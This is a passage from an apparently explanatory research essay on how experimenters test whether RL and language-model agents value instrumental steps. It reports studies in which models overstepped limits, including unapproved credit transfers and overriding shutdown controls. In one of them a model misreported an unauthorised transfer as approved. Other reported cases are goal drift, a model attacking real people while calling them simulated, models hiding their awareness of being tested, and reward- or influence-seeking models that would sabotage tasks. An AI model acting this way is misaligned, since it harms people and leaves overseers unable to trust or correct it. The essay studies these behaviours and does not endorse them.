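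A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network scores each object by adding a times its colour signal to b times its shape signal, and training requires only that a yellow line scores 1. If a yellow object gives a colour signal of 2 and a line gives a shape signal of 1, any a and b with 2a + b = 1 meet this requirement. If a and b start at zero, training changes each in proportion to its signal, so they end at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. A yellow gem then scores 0.8 and a red line 0.2. If the two signal strengths were swapped, the red line would score 0.8. The reward is the same in both cases, so the preference for yellow can't come from the reward.

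But the preference is a fact about the trained network. The settings were already 0.4 and 0.2 when training ended, before anyone had thought of a test. The reward didn't favour colour or shape, as the sceptic says, but it doesn't follow that the agent has no preference between them. Anyone who plans to use the agent where there are yellow gems and red lines needs to know which it will go for, whatever caused the preference.

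The objection is stronger against a single, very unusual test, where the network's ordinary processing may break down. If it does, the result won't predict what the agent does elsewhere. Experimenters can guard against this by moving away from the training situation in small steps. In CoinRun, for example, they could place the coin two squares from the end wall, then ten, then forty, and measure the invisible-coin baseline at each distance.

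Suppose the agent collects 70% of the coins that are two squares from the wall, and would collect 68% if they were invisible. These levels are almost the same as the training levels, so unfamiliarity can't explain why the agent doesn't pursue the coins. Suppose instead that it collects 99% of the coins at two squares, 90% at ten and 45% at forty, and would collect 40% at each distance if they were invisible. This agent pursues coins, but less so as they get further from their usual place. A single test at forty squares would have missed this. Similarly, the maze-solving mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was further from the corner.

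Experimenters can also compare several tests that each depart from training in a different way. In the key example, they could remove the door, leave it open, put the gem in the left room, or start the agent with a key in hand. Suppose an agent that values only gems has a 30% chance of fetching the useless key by accident in each test. If the accidents are independent, it will fetch the key in all four tests less than 1% of the time.

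The accidents may not be independent, though. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the network has a quirk, such as an attraction to anything yellow, that makes it fetch the key in every test. The chance of four misleading results then rises to about 11%. Agreement between tests is strong evidence only if a single quirk couldn't have produced it, so the tests should vary the key's colour, shape and position as well as the layout.

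It also helps to record how certain the agent is. Jucys and colleagues switched off 8,192 of the Minecraft agent's internal signals, one at a time, on every frame of a 15-second recording. This meaningfully changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was already uncertain whether to attack. Choices an agent makes with near certainty are therefore less likely to depend on a small accident inside the network.

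If well-controlled tests still give conflicting results, the agent may have no single value that explains its behaviour everywhere. The experimenter can then report which situations lead it to pursue the key. This would fit shard theory's claim that values are active only in certain contexts, but it wouldn't support the theory much unless shard theorists had predicted those contexts in advance.

### A checklist of controls

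None of the published tests of an agent's values described so far used all of these controls. The first three can be done before the main test, and a failure in any of them makes the main test hard to interpret.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Result that would support a value for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Check the training reward for points given for the step itself | Shaped reward, as in Minecraft | Fetching the key earned nothing |
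| Place each object alone in the test layout | Incompetence, or failure to see an object | The agent reaches each one reliably |
| Look for other behaviour that depends on the change | Failure to notice that the step is useless | The agent walks through the gap where the door was |
| Hide the key, and separately compare with random moves | Accidental pickups | The agent reaches the visible key far more often |
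| Make the gem visibly worthless but keep the door | Out-of-date predictions about where the key leads | The agent refuses the gem but still fetches the key |
| Block the usual path and change the starting position | Habit | The agent finds a new way to the key |
| Vary the length of the detour | Habit, and pickups that cost nothing | The agent accepts short detours and refuses very long ones |
| Replace the key with objects of the same colour or shape | Attraction to some other feature of the key | The agent won't go as far for the replacements |
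| Change one thing at a time, in small steps | Breakdown in strange situations | The agent already fetches the key after small changes |
| Repeat with many games, several random seeds and different kinds of test | Luck, and quirks of one network or layout | The results mostly agree |

Language models need a further control, because they may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

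## Language-model agents

In the comments under the *Team Shard Status Report*, Udell's group said it was leaving CoinRun for text adventures, games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. It expected to learn "many more bits" about how training shapes values by watching language models trained on such games. The comment doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a CoinRun level contains little for an agent to come to value, while the writer of a text adventure can add a lamp, a password or a guard in one sentence. If reaching the treasure takes ten steps, an experimenter can make each step useless in turn and get ten results from one trained model.

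The group also hoped to look at values inside a language model. It had trained a model on sentences about values and found that the model seemed to store facts about values in the same place as other facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. A commenter replied that this was a long way from removing a proxy from a model. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* describes the larger plan to instil a chosen value, such as niceness, in a powerful language model and then examine that value through the model's written reasoning. One reader asked why a general theory should specialise in language models, and doubted that written reasoning could ever reveal enough.

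Language models also change what a test can show. An experimenter can state a goal in the prompt, the text a model receives before it acts, so the model may pursue something that nobody trained it to pursue. Before any reinforcement learning, the model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including descriptions of games in which keys are valuable. It can also give reasons for what it does, though they may not be the real ones.

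### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues ran a language-model version of the key-and-gem test. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. For each move, it received the whole grid as text and answered with a direction. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

The researchers used three kinds of grid. In the first, a locked door blocks the way, so the agent needs the key. The second has a key but no door. The third has two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The researchers paired each game on this third kind with a game on an identical grid without the key. They ran 100 games on each of the first two kinds and 100 pairs of games on the third.

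| Grid | Reached the goal | Moves that were optimal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

When there was no door, the agent left the key alone in 83% of games, so it mostly treated the key as a means. But 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key, compared with about half for random moves on an open grid. Only about 3% of all moves were wasted, so the 75% figure is based on a small sample.

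In the grid with two paths, the agent passed the key 67% of the time. An agent with no preference would have passed it about half the time, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The agent may still have favoured that path for some reason other than the key. The paired grids could show whether it did, but the researchers don't report how often the agent took the same path when the key was absent. The agent succeeded in about four fewer games in a hundred with the key, which could easily be chance.

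The researchers prompted the model and didn't train it on these grids, so reward for reaching the goal can't explain why it tends to go for the key. They suggest that it learned to associate keys with progress in games during pretraining. The prompt may also contribute. Even when the grid had no door, the prompt included an explanation of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key before opening a door. A model that took this passage as an instruction would go for the key first. To see how much each source contributes, an experimenter could remove the passage in some games and call the key a pebble in others.

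In the same study, researchers trained classifiers to reconstruct grids without keys from the model's internal activations. The reconstructions put the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but often got the walls wrong. On average, about 58% of the agent's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed grid, so many of its mistakes may have come from representing the maze inaccurately. A similar classifier for doors could show whether an agent that fetches a useless key still represents a door that isn't there.

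Such a classifier wouldn't prove that the agent uses the information. When the researchers replaced activations in one layer at a time with those from a different grid, the agent's move never changed in 456 attempts. It changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested steps that would be more worrying for a model to value, such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. Some researchers expect capable agents to take these steps because they help with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence.

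Ten models worked as agents in simulated computer workspaces with files, tools and written policies. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut was to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, the agent could override maintenance or shutdown controls.

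Each task came in eight versions that differed in a few controlled respects. Every model attempted every version three times, which gave 210 runs per version and 1,680 in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
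| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 |

The two versions that permit the shortcut come closest to the useless-step design. A model that valued spare credits for their own sake would have reason to take them in both versions, but the count fell from 17 to 1 when the credits no longer helped. This suggests that the models took the shortcut mainly as a means to finish the task. They may still have valued the credits weakly for their own sake, because a model that has finished its task may never look for more to do.

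Blocking the official route had the largest effect. The researchers reviewed all 86 runs and judged that the shortcut served the task in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first. When the budget task had no permitted solution, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Most of the cases behind these averages come from a few models and tasks. Two of Google's Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, and three tasks account for 73, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. If the agents had a strong drive to acquire resources, being able to report the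 obstacle would probably not have reduced the shortcuts so much.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues still decline to say what the models want. They recorded actions, and a model might transfer credits because it judged that this would help, because it misread a rule, or because of an association from training. They also don't treat a model's written reasoning as a direct record of its motives. Some of the models' final reports contradicted what they had done, including one that described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Even if a model took a shortcut purely because it was useful, that would show only that the shortcut helped with one task, whereas instrumental convergence requires the same behaviour to help with many different goals.

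### When a temporary goal persists

Someone who starts saving to buy a house may end up saving for its own sake. *Intrinsification* is the corresponding failure in an AI system, in which an instrumental goal becomes permanent. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of it in four models from 2024.

Each model managed a simulated share portfolio. In the prompt, its goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it was to pursue profit first as an intermediate step, for example until the fund reached $5 billion. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 rounds of trading. The model then had ten rounds to return to low-emission shares and sell the others, as instructed in the prompt.

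The researchers measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. One score compares the percentage of the budget invested in low-emission companies with the percentage in a run that had no profit phase. If these are 60% and 80%, for example, the score is 0.2. A second score measures the agent's failure to sell shares in high-emission companies.

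Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0 for its purchases in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for failing to sell in the hardest condition, which combined the longest profit phase with messages urging the fund to chase profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking, even without such messages. When the researchers asked the models at the end what goal they were following, Sonnet always named the assigned goal. GPT-4o mini usually named profit or a mixture of the two goals.

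Further experiments suggest that the text of the conversation caused GPT-4o mini's drift, although the results look like intrinsification. When the researchers deleted the conversation at the end of the profit phase and kept only the portfolio and the original instructions, drift no longer increased with the length of the phase. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so whatever kept the models seeking profit must have been in the deleted text.

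In another experiment, the researchers replaced the models' own earlier messages with random strings. The more random strings the conversation contained, the more the models failed to act on the assigned goal, even though they had no apparent reason to value the strings. A single filler message of the same overall length generally had much less effect, so distance from the original instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause. Arike and colleagues think the models were copying the pattern of their earlier responses, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

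This resembles a habit more than a terminal value, though unusually for a habit, it lasts only as long as the conversation. Some of the drift could also occur because the model didn't notice the change, since it had to use a tool to find out that the fund had reached its target. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by excluding runs in which the model never checked.

The study tested only goals given in a prompt, so it can't show whether reinforcement makes an instrumental goal permanent. The researchers also advise against using this environment to compare newer models, because Sonnet already performed almost perfectly in it.

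### Training the step, then making it useless

None of these three studies trained a language model on a task with a necessary step and then made the step useless. An experiment could do this in a text adventure without relying on what the model has read about keys.

Suppose the player has to deliver a parcel to a room behind a locked hatch, which opens only for someone carrying a *dovik*. The game also contains a *larpel*, which does nothing. Both words are invented, and they swap roles for half the models. Delivering the parcel earns 1 point, and each command subtracts 0.05. The prompt is to deliver the parcel quickly and doesn't mention either object, so the model has to discover from the game what a dovik does.

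In the test, the hatch is open, and the room description says so. Fetching the dovik from a side room takes three extra commands and lowers the reward by 0.15. The experimenter compares three versions of the model: the original, a copy trained with the hatch always open, and a copy trained with the hatch always locked. Here is one possible result, with each number based on 400 games.

| Model | Fetches the dovik | Fetches the larpel |
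|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 6% |
| Trained with an open hatch | 2% | 2% |
| Trained with a locked hatch | 45% | 5% |

These percentages would be accurate to within about five points. They would show that learning to use the dovik had made the model seek it, since neither pretraining nor general practice at the game had produced the same behaviour. If the original model already fetched both objects in 45% of games, the most likely explanation would be that it had learned in pretraining to associate adventure games with collecting things.

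The experimenter could control for the prompt by repeating the test with the training prompt, a reworded version, and a version that adds a reminder that the hatch is open. If only the reminder reduces the 45% to almost nothing, the model had probably overlooked the hatch. If any change of wording does so, training has tied the action to a particular prompt, as one would expect of a habit. A value becomes a more plausible explanation if the model fetches the dovik with all three prompts, and from rooms where it has never found one.

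To check further what the model has noticed, the experimenter could copy the conversation just before the model chooses and ask it, in the copy, whether the hatch is open. Asking in the original game might draw the model's attention to the hatch and change what it does next.

### Wanting the score instead of the task

A model might also fetch the dovik because it wants a high score and guesses that the grader expects the usual routine. Højmark and colleagues' experiments, in which a model's behaviour followed what it had learned about its grader, make this a serious alternative. In its 2026 analysis, Redwood Research uses the name *fitness-seekers* for models with this motive or one close to it. They aim at some part of the process by which training and developers select a model's behaviour:

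- *reward on the episode*: the score for the task as a whole;
- *return on the action*: the future reward that determines how strongly training reinforces one action;
- *influence*: being the model that developers go on to use, even if this means giving up reward.

One reason to expect such motives is that each is a single goal that applies throughout training. A model that wanted something long-term and sought reward only as a means would need extra reasoning to connect the two. That reasoning doesn't change how the model behaves in training, so it might fade and leave a desire for reward. But a patchwork of narrower motives could earn just as much reward, and is closer to what shard theory predicts. As with the grid agents, good performance in training doesn't show which of these motives a model has.

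The first two motives lead to the same behaviour when the only reward comes at the end of a task, as it usually does for language models. To tell them apart, a test must score each message individually. Suppose a model can score 1 point with its current message, or give up that point so that a later message scores 3. If each message gets credit only for its own points, a model that seeks return on the action will take the 1 point, while a model that seeks the highest total will give it up.

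The experimenter has to make fitness-seeking and valuing the task conflict to tell them apart. Redwood Research discusses *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training on an isolated computer and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then decide not to use the model. The table gives the predictions for this test and two others, assuming the model believes what it is told.

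| What the model learns | If it values the task | If it seeks reward | If it seeks influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now rewards something other than the task | Keeps doing the task | Does what the grader rewards | Does whatever will keep it in use |
| It can set its own reward to the maximum, but the developers will then not use it | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| Doing the task well will earn full reward but lead to its replacement | Does the task well | Does the task well | Does the task badly |

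No single row clearly separates all three motives. A model that declines the offer in the second row may value the task, may want influence, or may want reward but suspect a trick. Training a model to decline could teach it only to disbelieve the offer. The methods can also interfere with one another. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs with invented documents, and a developer known for this will find it harder to get a model to believe an honest offer.

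Telling a model that nobody is scoring it is a weaker test than moving the reward elsewhere. A reward-seeker may act as if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, because a model that reduced its effort whenever it wrongly thought training was over would have received less reward. It would then continue the task, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it valued the task. Moving the reward avoids this mistake because a reward-seeker that assumes it is still in training has reason to follow the reward.

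These motives are all idealised, and real models probably have a mixture of them. According to Redwood Research, a small amount of long-term ambition in that mixture would hardly affect an honest test, because the immediate reward would outweigh it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort any of these tests, and may be getting harder to detect. An experimenter would look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, which monitors also often read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before developers deploy them. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), these pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

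A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from *invariance*, behaving the same whether or not one suspects a test. Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested when it audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activations. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked the awareness to a substantive choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

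Counting how often models mention a test can badly underestimate their awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear mentions of testing in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, and acknowledge that they can't tell how much awareness went unexpressed. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that never took a shortcut in their benchmark. It may avoid shortcuts everywhere, or it may have recognised some of the tasks as tests.

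In the dovik game, a model's awareness of being tested could distort the result in either direction. The model might ignore the dovik because an unnecessary detour looks like the mistake the test is designed to catch, or fetch it because it assumes that such a conspicuous object must matter.

A model's own account of its situation doesn't resolve the problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which a model under evaluation tried to attack real people unrelated to its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the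 model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Asking a copy of the model whether the hatch is open has the same weakness, because the answer may not match the belief the model acts on. A safer test also checks that the model walks straight through the open hatch when there is no dovik in the game.

To measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, an experimenter can present the same choice in an obviously artificial game and in a task that resembles ordinary work. In the work version, a model might learn to look up a reference number before filing a report, and later receive the number in the request. If it takes the useless step in 45% of the realistic cases and 5% of the artificial ones, the artificial test misses most of the behaviour. Equal rates suggest that awareness has little effect, but only if the model suspects a test less often in the realistic version. If it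 suspects a test in nearly every case, the comparison can't measure the effect of awareness. The experimenter may then have to search records of ordinary use for unnecessary lookups, without being able to control what else differed between cases.
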